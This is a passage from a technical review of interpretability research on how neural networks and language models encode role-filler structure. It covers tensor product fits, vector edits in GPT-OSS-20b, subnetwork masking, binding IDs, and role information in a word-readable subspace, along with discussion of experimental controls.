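| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With two-way positions, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the lists right in each of ten training runs. Counting positions from the right worked nearly as well and counting from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to begin with the last letter. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, failed.

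McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With two-way positions, the average accuracy was 0.973 for one of the twelve combinations and above 0.99 for the rest. The bag-of-words scheme failed every time. But it worked fairly well for networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. This is a useful check that the method doesn't find order in every network.

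A larger number of roles doesn't explain the success of two-way positions either. There are only 21 two-way positions and 729 possible pairs of neighbours, yet the neighbour scheme did worse than the two-way scheme for every design and task.

The result for ordinary transformers is less informative than the others because these models keep one vector per letter, so each vector has to hold only one letter and its position. For a harder test, the researchers built a transformer whose decoder could use only the vector at the first position, which then had to encode the whole list. The 0.973 score on the reversing task came from this design.

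A two-way position also determines the length of the list, since a letter with none before it and three after it must belong to a list of four. Each of the 21 roles is a position in a list of a particular length, from one to six. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a network encodes "first" in the same way in short lists as in long ones.

### The vector at the full stop

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models with publicly available parameters, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. First they trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the sentence from the full stop's vector. This transformer was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was usually right more than 85% of the time for lists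 of nouns and more than 50% of the time for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

They then gave this transformer the formula's vectors in place of the models' own. For the simple sentences, with subject, verb and object as the roles, every output was correct. For lists, using two-way positions as the roles worked about as well as using the models' own vectors. A scheme in which each word's role was the previous word did much worse, although it had 301 roles and the two-way scheme had 12.

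Complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", can be used to compare word order with grammar. Two-way positions fitted clearly better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers retrained the separate transformer to write out a parse tree. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order. The perfect score on simple sentences is no evidence against this, because their subject is always the second word.

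For complex sentences, the separate transformer was often more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 0.96 with the formula's vectors and 0.71 with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors follow the role-filler structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the formula is also given the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's own vectors have lost.

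A loose fit can therefore still get a high score. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured the fit directly, using sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The formula explained more than 90% of the variance for three models that specialise in sentence vectors, but for three language models they report only that it explained more than 60%. Only the subject, verb and object varied between sentences, so the full stop's vector could depend only on those words. The unexplained variance must therefore come from interactions between particular words, which a sum with one term per word can't express, or from imperfect fitting.

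### Replacing the whole input in GPT-OSS-20b

To test whether GPT-OSS-20b itself uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors while it did six tasks. Experiments on a separately trained transformer can't show whether the language model uses it.

| Task | Example | Roles in the best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | Choose what follows from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" | 1,772 |
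| Code | Predict the output of a short function that edits a list | 3,771 |
| Passives | Turn "The spy helped the poet" into the passive | 1,130 |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present | 1,130 |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 1,283 |

The researchers did not change the vectors for the instructions and worked examples, because these were the same for every problem within a task. They replaced the vectors for the rest of the prompt, at every token and layer, and then let the model write its answer.

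The best scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the earlier token's place in the task with the current token's place. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" encodes "The", "spy" and "helped", and "spy" has the role "subject noun, within the vector for the verb". With this scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors combine several fillers and roles.

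This is much stronger evidence than the experiments on the full stop, because the model's answers depend on the replacement. But the formula replaces only the encoding of the problem, so the result is about how the model stores −6 and 3 and doesn't show how it multiplies them. The model first generates a formatting marker and computes the marker's vectors in the usual way, so it can still do the multiplication there.

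For the three grammar tasks, a scheme based only on word positions did almost as well as the one based on grammatical roles. The grammatical scheme had more roles (1,130 for passives and 993 for tense), so its small lead is weak evidence that the model uses grammar for these tasks.

### Changing one filler or one role

If a representation is a sum of pairs, researchers should be able to take out one pair and put in another. For a network that handles lists of letters, the prediction is

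$$h(\text{Q M Z})-W\,\text{vec}(f_Z\otimes r_{3})+W\,\text{vec}(f_U\otimes r_{3})\approx h(\text{Q M U})$$

Here $h$ is the network's own vector, and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. The network should now behave as if the third letter had been U. This worked almost every time in the small networks that encode a list in one vector.

In GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues had to edit, at every layer, all the vectors that contain the item according to the formula. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

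| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Change an item in a list in the code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
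| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

All but one of these are above the overall average, so some of the other types must have done considerably worse.

Editing a word's own vector was nearly enough to change a filler, but changing a role succeeded substantially less often when the researchers left the other words' vectors alone. The model apparently gets a word's identity mostly from the word's own position but uses several positions to determine its role in the sentence.

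The edits also help to separate grammar from word order. Consider these two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and attaching it to "librarian" makes it the eighth. But grammatically, the first change moves it from a phrase about the subject to the object, while the second moves it from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only word positions, an edit computed for one sentence should work on the other. In the tense task, each edit worked on its own sentence 100% of the time and on the other sentence 0%. The results for relative clauses were less clear. In one comparison, edits computed for the other sentence still worked 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the matching edits. Word position therefore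 probably plays some part, but it can't explain the whole effect.

These edits are also the best available answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the supposed parts of such a vector have no effects of their own. Changing one part changes the model's answer in the predicted way, whatever else the sentence contains. The edited vector keeps everything that the formula failed to fit in the original sentence, but this leftover usually doesn't prevent the intended answer. Other ways of dividing the vector might still predict the answers equally well.

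### Leaving pairs out of the fit

The evidence so far is compatible with a representation that is only a list of role-filler pairs. A network could have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", then add up the vectors each sentence needs. Replacing or editing pairs would work just as well in such a network.

The formula can even imitate such a list. The experiments on lists of nouns used 300 nouns and filler vectors with 300 entries, so each noun could have its own entry. $W$ could then store a separate vector for each noun in each position.

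McCoy and colleagues therefore left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they excluded every list with C in third place, so the formula had to predict the vector for C in third place from lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place. This is possible only if the pairs share structure, because the remaining data could not be used to predict a vector unrelated to the others.

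Outputs can still be right by elimination, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the formula has never seen A, C or D in those positions. A formula that stores each letter-position pair separately could at best place M, Q and W correctly and guess how the other three letters fill the gaps. Only one of the $3!=6$ possible arrangements is right. With $n$ missing pairs, the best possible accuracy for such a formula is $1/n!$, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 0.8% for five. Success with one missing pair is therefore no evidence of shared structure, but success with five would be very hard to explain without it.

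To check this reasoning, the researchers built two encoders whose structure they knew. One was a tensor product representation with random fillers and roles, and the other gave each filler-role pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs. On missing pairs, it succeeded with the first encoder and failed completely with the second. High accuracy on familiar pairs is therefore no evidence that an encoder combines fillers and roles by a rule rather than storing a separate vector for each pair.

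Most of the trained networks passed. Among the small ones, only the ordinary transformer on the interleaving task failed. All seven language models clearly beat the baseline at the full stop, although the first layer of some did not. In tests with five missing pairs, accuracy was between 86% and 90% for Gemma, Llama and OLMo.

GPT-OSS-20b passed on every task except arithmetic. With two missing pairs, for which the baseline is 50%, accuracy was 43% for arithmetic, 94% for syllogisms and 100% for code and the three grammar tasks. (These percentages, like those for Gemma, Llama and OLMo, come from the missing pairs that the researchers used to tune the method, not the separate pairs they used for the final test.) The failure on arithmetic may be due to a limit of the test, because there are only ten digits and the researchers excluded three from each place, which left few examples for learning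 how a place affects a digit.

The results depend heavily on a penalty that pushes the formula to use as few dimensions as possible for its fillers and roles, so that the words have to share them. Without it, accuracy on five missing pairs in the three language models was zero. Needing the penalty doesn't undermine the positive result, because no penalty could produce correct predictions for unrelated vectors. But it makes a failure on this test hard to interpret, since the formula may have had enough freedom to memorise the pairs.

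The excluded pairs were withheld only when fitting the formula, not when training the network. The test therefore shows that the network's representations of known combinations follow a rule, but it doesn't show whether the network would handle a new combination correctly. McCoy and colleagues use this distinction to explain why networks with regular representations can still fail on familiar words in new roles, as in COGS. Their example is word2vec, which would have no useful vector for "queen" if its training text had never included the word, however regular the rest of the space was.

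### How much the researcher supplies

DISCOVER needs a role scheme, and the schemes for GPT-OSS-20b contain much knowledge about the tasks. In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have come before it, so the roles contain part of the interaction between the symbols before any fitting starts. In the extreme case, a scheme could give the words of each sentence roles that no other sentence uses, and the formula would become a lookup table. The formal definition of compositionality is so easy to satisfy for the same reason. The test with missing pairs is the main protection against this problem, because a role used in only one sentence would give the formula nothing to generalise from.

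The number of roles can't explain all the results, because the best scheme for syllogisms fitted better than the two-way scheme despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues applied an earlier version of DISCOVER to recurrent networks trained on SCAN. That version learned the roles instead of taking them from the researcher. McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to test how networks encode structure, separately from the problem of discovering which features they encode.

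A successful fit doesn't identify the scheme the network uses. If a network encoded only positions from the left, two-way positions would fit it perfectly too, because they contain the same information and more. To find out what the network encodes, researchers would have to remove information from the scheme until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues did not try this. For GPT-OSS-20b, they also assumed the same roles at every layer, although different layers probably encode different things.

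Nor does the fit identify how the network combines fillers with roles. Some other schemes multiply the two vectors entry by entry. If "cat" is (1, 2) and subject is (2, 1), this gives (2, 2), which is the diagonal of the full matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A linear map can pick out the diagonal, so the formula covers this scheme as a special case. McCoy and colleagues point out that the formula also covers all the main alternatives, which are called vector symbolic architectures. They regard their evidence as support for the whole family.

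The full replacement covers only one large model, partly because it took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. The inputs are also limited to sentences generated from templates, using only words that are single tokens for GPT-OSS-20b. A short conventional program could solve all six tasks perfectly. Ordinary text has idioms, ambiguous words and pronouns, so a fixed vector for each filler may fit it much less well.

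### Competing explanations

Zhang and McCoy, the second of whom also led the work on GPT-OSS-20b, argue that role-filler structure explains why several other methods work. From a single fitted formula for each network, they constructed four familiar tools without training them in the usual way:

- **Analogies.** Replacing one filler always adds the same vector, whatever the rest of the sentence is, so the formula predicts arithmetic like that of "king" and "queen". The constructed offsets did as well as real ones or better.
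- **Linear probes.** Undoing $W$ and then unbinding a role are both linear steps, so together they form a probe. The constructed probes largely matched trained ones, and did badly at the same positions.
- **Learned dictionaries.** A dictionary with one entry for each filler in each role explained 96% of the variance in the models' vectors on average, slightly less than trained dictionaries usually did.
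- **Patching.** This method copies a vector from one run of a model into another. The researchers computed the difference between two runs as "linguist as subject" minus "actor as subject". The effects differed from those of ordinary patching by only about 0.001 on average.

This is a real simplification, but it isn't strong evidence for tensor products. If the representation were just a list of unrelated role-filler pairs, we would also expect constant offsets, a dictionary with one entry per pair, and successful patching. Only the sharing of one filler vector between roles would distinguish tensor products from such a list. The evidence for this sharing again comes from missing pairs, on which Zhang and McCoy report success in an exploratory experiment. The unification also remains untested on varied text, because their sequences all had six items and their sentences all had the same structure.

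Researchers also disagree about what the results imply for the older debate over symbols. Following Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues hold that neural networks approximate symbolic systems. They reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks implement a symbolic system exactly. As support, they note that the edits to GPT-OSS-20b worked only 90.3% of the time. But an edit can also fail because the formula describes the model slightly inaccurately, even if the model's own structure is exact.

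None of this explains how a transformer would produce the structure, since it has no step that multiplies a filler vector by a role vector. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention does something similar. On this account, queries and keys act as roles, the vectors that attention copies act as fillers, and adding each layer's output to the running total stores many pairs together. The transformer would then confuse variables whose roles overlap too much. The paper is a conceptual synthesis of existing work, so the proposal still needs direct tests.

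An attention head could produce one term of the formula, because it applies its own linear map to whatever it copies. A head that reliably found the subject would add a term like $M_{\text{subj}}f_{\text{cats}}$ to the vector, using the same map for every noun. One could test this by looking for heads whose maps match the fitted $M_{\text{subj}}$ and $M_{\text{obj}}$, then disabling them and checking whether the model confuses who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knittel and colleagues that found some evidence of role-filler processing in GPT-2. A model could also bind words differently, for instance by giving an entity and its attribute matching tags.

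## Interventions on subnetworks and on bindings

Researchers test whether a model uses the structure that a probe finds in its vectors by changing the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected if it uses that structure. The edits to GPT-OSS-20b were one such intervention. Others remove some of a network's weights, swap the tags that may link one word to another, or delete the small part of a model's vectors that researchers can translate into words.

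### Removing half of a task

A network can solve a task made of two smaller tasks by giving each its own set of weights. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call this structural compositionality. In one of their tasks, a network sees four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick out the fourth. It could check for "inside" and "contact" separately, or compare each picture with a stored template that combines both.

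They trained a network on the whole task and froze its weights. Then they trained a binary mask that removed some of the weights, so that the remaining subnetwork could judge "inside" while ignoring "contact". A penalty favored masks that kept fewer weights.

If the network has separate weights for the two checks, the subnetwork should do better when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" rule than when it breaks only the "contact" rule. Removing the subnetwork from the full network should lower performance on "inside" but not on "contact". If the two checks share their weights, performance on the two rules should not differ in either test.

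The subnetworks showed the predicted difference for every combination of network and task, but removing them gave mixed results. The table lists the checks for which removing the subnetwork had significantly different effects on the two kinds of picture ($p<0.05$) in two convolutional networks. "Number" means checking how many shapes a picture contains.

| Task | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
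| Inside and contact | Neither | Contact |
| Inside and number | Both | Neither |
| Contact and number | Contact | Contact |

BERT-small, a transformer with four layers, did similar tasks with sentences. In one, the odd sentence had a subject and verb that didn't agree, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". Removal had a significant effect for the subject's number but not for the verb's. In the other task, which used words like "himself", the effect was significant for both the pronoun and the noun it refers to. Altogether, 8 of the 16 removal tests were significant.

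Lepori and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, but it never exceeded 86% accuracy on any of the picture tasks, so they left it out. Their evidence about transformers therefore comes only from BERT-small.

In a control experiment, masks trained on networks with random weights also found subnetworks that did one check and not the other, so finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Removing the subnetwork is more informative, because this usually affected trained and random networks differently. The exceptions were three of the six ResNet50 results: both checks in the "inside and contact" task, and "number" when paired with "contact".

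The comparison also somewhat favours the trained networks. For each one, the researchers tried up to 24 settings for training the mask and chose the one with the largest removal effect on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 handles "contact" in a small, separate subnetwork and "number" more diffusely. The removal results support the separation, but in two of the three ResNet50s trained on that task, the subnetworks for "contact" were the larger ones. They kept 6 to 8 million weights, while those for "number" kept fewer than 700,000.

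Pretraining BERT-small on ordinary text made its subnetworks more consistently separable, although two of the three pretrained copies failed to learn one version of the "himself" task. Pretraining made no clear difference for ResNet50. But the vision networks were pretrained only on pictures from the tasks, whereas BERT was pretrained on much broader text, so these results don't show that language and vision differ.

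### Separate weights and compositional vectors

A network's weights stay the same for every input, while its vectors change with the input, and either can be separable into parts when the other isn't. A network could check "inside" and "contact" with separate weights but pass on only a single "yes" or "no", from which later layers can't recover the two answers. A network could also apply one matrix to every subject and another to every object, which produces compositional vectors without reserving any weights for "cats". A mask trained to isolate "cats as subject" might then be unable to remove any weights without harming how the network handles other subjects.

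Separate weights don't guarantee success on new combinations either. Lepori and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that subnetworks that solved one portion of SCAN often failed on another. Csordás's team didn't look for a subnetwork for a specific function, such as repeating a command, so a reusable one might still exist. To find out how a network links "cats" to "subject", researchers have to change its vectors.

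### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA-30b short texts about where people live. In one of them, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. They proposed that it does so by adding a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vector for each person and each country:

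$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ encodes the person and $f_A(a)$ encodes the country, while $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the matching tags for pair $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

They first replaced the vectors for one country with those for a different country from another text. The model's answer changed for the person paired with that country but not for the other person. Next, they made the stored vectors for the two countries appear to have swapped places, which is possible because LLaMA applies position information separately at each layer. The answers hardly changed, so the link between person and country must be in the vectors themselves, not their positions.

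Feng and Steinhardt's most specific test changed only the tags. They averaged the first country's vector and the second country's vector over many texts, which cancels out the particular countries, so subtracting the first average from the second gives the difference between their tags. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

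| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same edits with random vectors of equal length | 97–98% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. An edit that only damaged the vectors would have left accuracy near 50%, since there were two answers to choose from. Swapping both sets of tags makes them match again, and the model returns to its original answers.

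The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from a different task. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from sentences about who likes which fruit, and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. With random vectors it was 31%, about chance. The edits worked better in larger models.

Each tagged vector has a simple compositional structure: it is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the tag. But as with position vectors, adding all the tagged vectors together would lose the binding, because the total is the same whether Alice goes with France or with Thailand. The scheme works only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token and can compare them.

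That comparison depends on the distance between tags. In LLaMA-13b, accuracy fell to about 50% when Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs tags that were close together, and it recovered when the tags were further apart. They also found that weighted sums of tags usually work as tags, while random vectors don't. This is causal evidence that a model uses similarities among its own vectors, at least for matching tags, but it doesn't show that the content of "France" comes from its distance to "Thailand".

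Models do not use tags for every task. The researchers tested Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, on multiple-choice questions. They compared a text that listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" with one that had the letters swapped. The end of each option and the space after it were the same in both texts, yet copying only their vectors from one text to the other was almost enough to swap the answers. Those vectors must already have contained the option's letter, so the model had bound the letter to the option directly.

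### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that one kind of pointer is not enough for 20 pairs. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and changed the vector that each model uses to look up its answer, not the vectors for the people and things in the list.

Suppose the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves an answer. The model's answer then depends on what the copied vector specifies.

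| Mechanism | What the vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

In Gemma-2-2b, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the others came from neighbouring places. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the requested word was the last in its group, and on the reflexive one when it was the first. This makes sense in a GPT-style model, because in "Tim loves tea" the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea", so the model can't find Tim by searching for a vector that does.

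The reflexive mechanism needed another check, because the copied vector might already have contained the answer "pie". The researchers therefore changed the second text's answer to "cod", a word absent from the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. At the earlier layer, the vector seems to hold a pointer to a word in the text, which fails if the word is missing.

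Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that scores each group $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms select the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The formula's first term is a bell curve that becomes wider in the middle of the list, and each of the other terms adds to the score of only one group. On one task in Gemma-2-2b, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's output probabilities was 0.95 out of 1. A formula that always picked the group at position $i_P$ scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

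This is consistent with the earlier finding that moving the vectors has little effect, because Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that already had their tags, and a tag can still encode that its pair was second in the list. If the tags of neighbouring pairs become more alike as lists get longer, that would also explain why the model confuses those pairs. A successful swap in a text with two pairs doesn't show that the model handles longer texts the same way.

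### Roles in the word-readable subspace

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of a language model's vectors that researchers can read out as words. It is built from the same kind of word directions that Murphy and Brostow compared across models. According to *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), this part accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in the vectors, yet swapping concepts within it has a decisive effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether it also represents who did what to whom.

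Dawlah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which was further trained to follow instructions. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied each person's role separately from their place in the sentence. For example, "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse was treated by the doctor" have the same roles but a different order. To isolate the word-readable part of a vector, they found the 16 word directions that together matched the vector best. They then used linear probes to predict from the vector at the end of the sentence whether a person was acting or acted upon.

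| What the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Full vector without the word-readable part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Word-readable part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Probes that could multiply entries of the vector, as reading a tensor product might require, did no better. The comparison with random directions is imperfect, because the 16 word directions can differ from sentence to sentence while the random ones stay the same. But removing the word-readable part from the full vector barely lowers accuracy, so most of the information about roles must be elsewhere.

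The high scores don't show that the models have one general code for "the person acting". A probe trained on some pairs of people and tested on another pair was only 28% accurate at the end of the sentence, even with the full vector. At the person's own token, it was 59–64% accurate with the full vector and 51–52% accurate with the word-readable part.

The researchers also tried to change the roles by pushing the vectors along a fitted direction. In one example, the model answers "Who treated someone?" after reading a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer. Its log-odds for "doctor" over "lawyer" are +8.75 for "The doctor treated the lawyer" and −2.38 for "The lawyer treated the doctor". A push that interferes with the binding should shrink the gap between these numbers, whereas one that merely makes "doctor" a more likely answer raises both and leaves the gap about the same.

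In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the log-odds by 0.94 and pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, while pushing along a random direction lowered them by 0.01. Steering also worked in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in Qwen. The gap did not change more than it did with control directions in any of the models. A positive binding score would have meant that the gap had shrunk, but in Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, the strongest push gave a score of −0.18, and an equally strong push along the direction for someone not in the sentence gave −0.22.

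So steering changed what two of the models reported about roles without measurably changing the bindings. However, the researchers had fitted the direction on examples of both roles together, to make the model name one person instead of the other. A direction fitted this way should shift the answer in both roles, whether or not the subspace contains bindings.

### Removing the subspace

Removing the word-readable part is a more direct test of whether the model needs it. Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active word directions from the vector at the person's token. They measured how much of its preference for the correct answer the model lost on the question about roles, and subtracted the loss on a recall question about which person matched a professional cue. The last two columns give this difference in percentage points.

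| Model | Role accuracy before and after | Extra loss on roles | Extra loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0%, 76.8% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3%, 73.6% | 27.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0%, 74.0% | 27.5 | 0.6 |

Only Gemma-3-27B-IT shows clear damage specific to binding, and the result was similar with three versions of the word directions. The result for Gemma-3-12B seems inconclusive, though the researchers count it as showing no such damage. Its extra loss was just as large, but its accuracy on the recall question also fell, and the two questions didn't meet the condition of being equally difficult. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three models with instruction training, so either difference could explain its clearer result.

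Removing the word directions can hurt performance even if they don't contain the roles, because later layers may need them to find the right person before using role information stored elsewhere.

The results also differ between parts of the same network. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, roles are easy to read from the full vector at the end of a sentence but hard to read from its word-readable part. Deleting the word-readable part damages binding at the person's token but makes almost no difference at the end of the sentence. Anyone claiming that a model does or doesn't represent who did what to whom therefore has to specify the layer, token and part of the vector.

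### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to a network will disrupt something, so a convincing experiment compares the chosen edit with a random one. For vectors, this means editing along the same number of random directions. For Lepori and colleagues' masks, the closest equivalent would be to remove an equal number of randomly chosen weights from the same trained network. Comparing with their untrained networks instead tests whether training produced the pattern.

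The two edits also have to be equally strong. Deleting ten random directions may hardly change a vector if most of its length lies in other directions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the two deletions at the person's token changed the vectors by amounts within 7% of each other, so the size of the change can't explain why only one of them harmed binding. In Qwen, deleting the word directions changed the vectors about five times as much as deleting random ones. Any harm to binding would have been hard to interpret, because the larger change alone might have caused it. But binding hardly suffered despite the larger change, which makes the negative result more convincing.

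A control using random directions can't show whether an edit harms binding specifically or the model's abilities in general. For that, researchers also need to test a task that the edit should not affect, such as Dawlah and colleagues' recall question. This task must be about as difficult as the main one. Otherwise, the edit may hurt the harder task more simply because the model had less margin for error on it. Lepori and colleagues' design includes such a task, since removing "inside" should not affect "contact".

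A negative result is hard to interpret without evidence that the edit could have worked. Dawlah and colleagues tried to turn one person into another, such as a doctor into a nurse, by exchanging their word directions. This raised the probability of the new answer by less than half a percentage point in all three models, so their steering may also have been too weak to change the bindings. They propose replacing the vector with one from a sentence in which the roles are reversed. If that reversed the model's answer and an equally strong edit along the fitted direction still didn't affect the binding, weak steering would no longer be a good explanation for the negative result.
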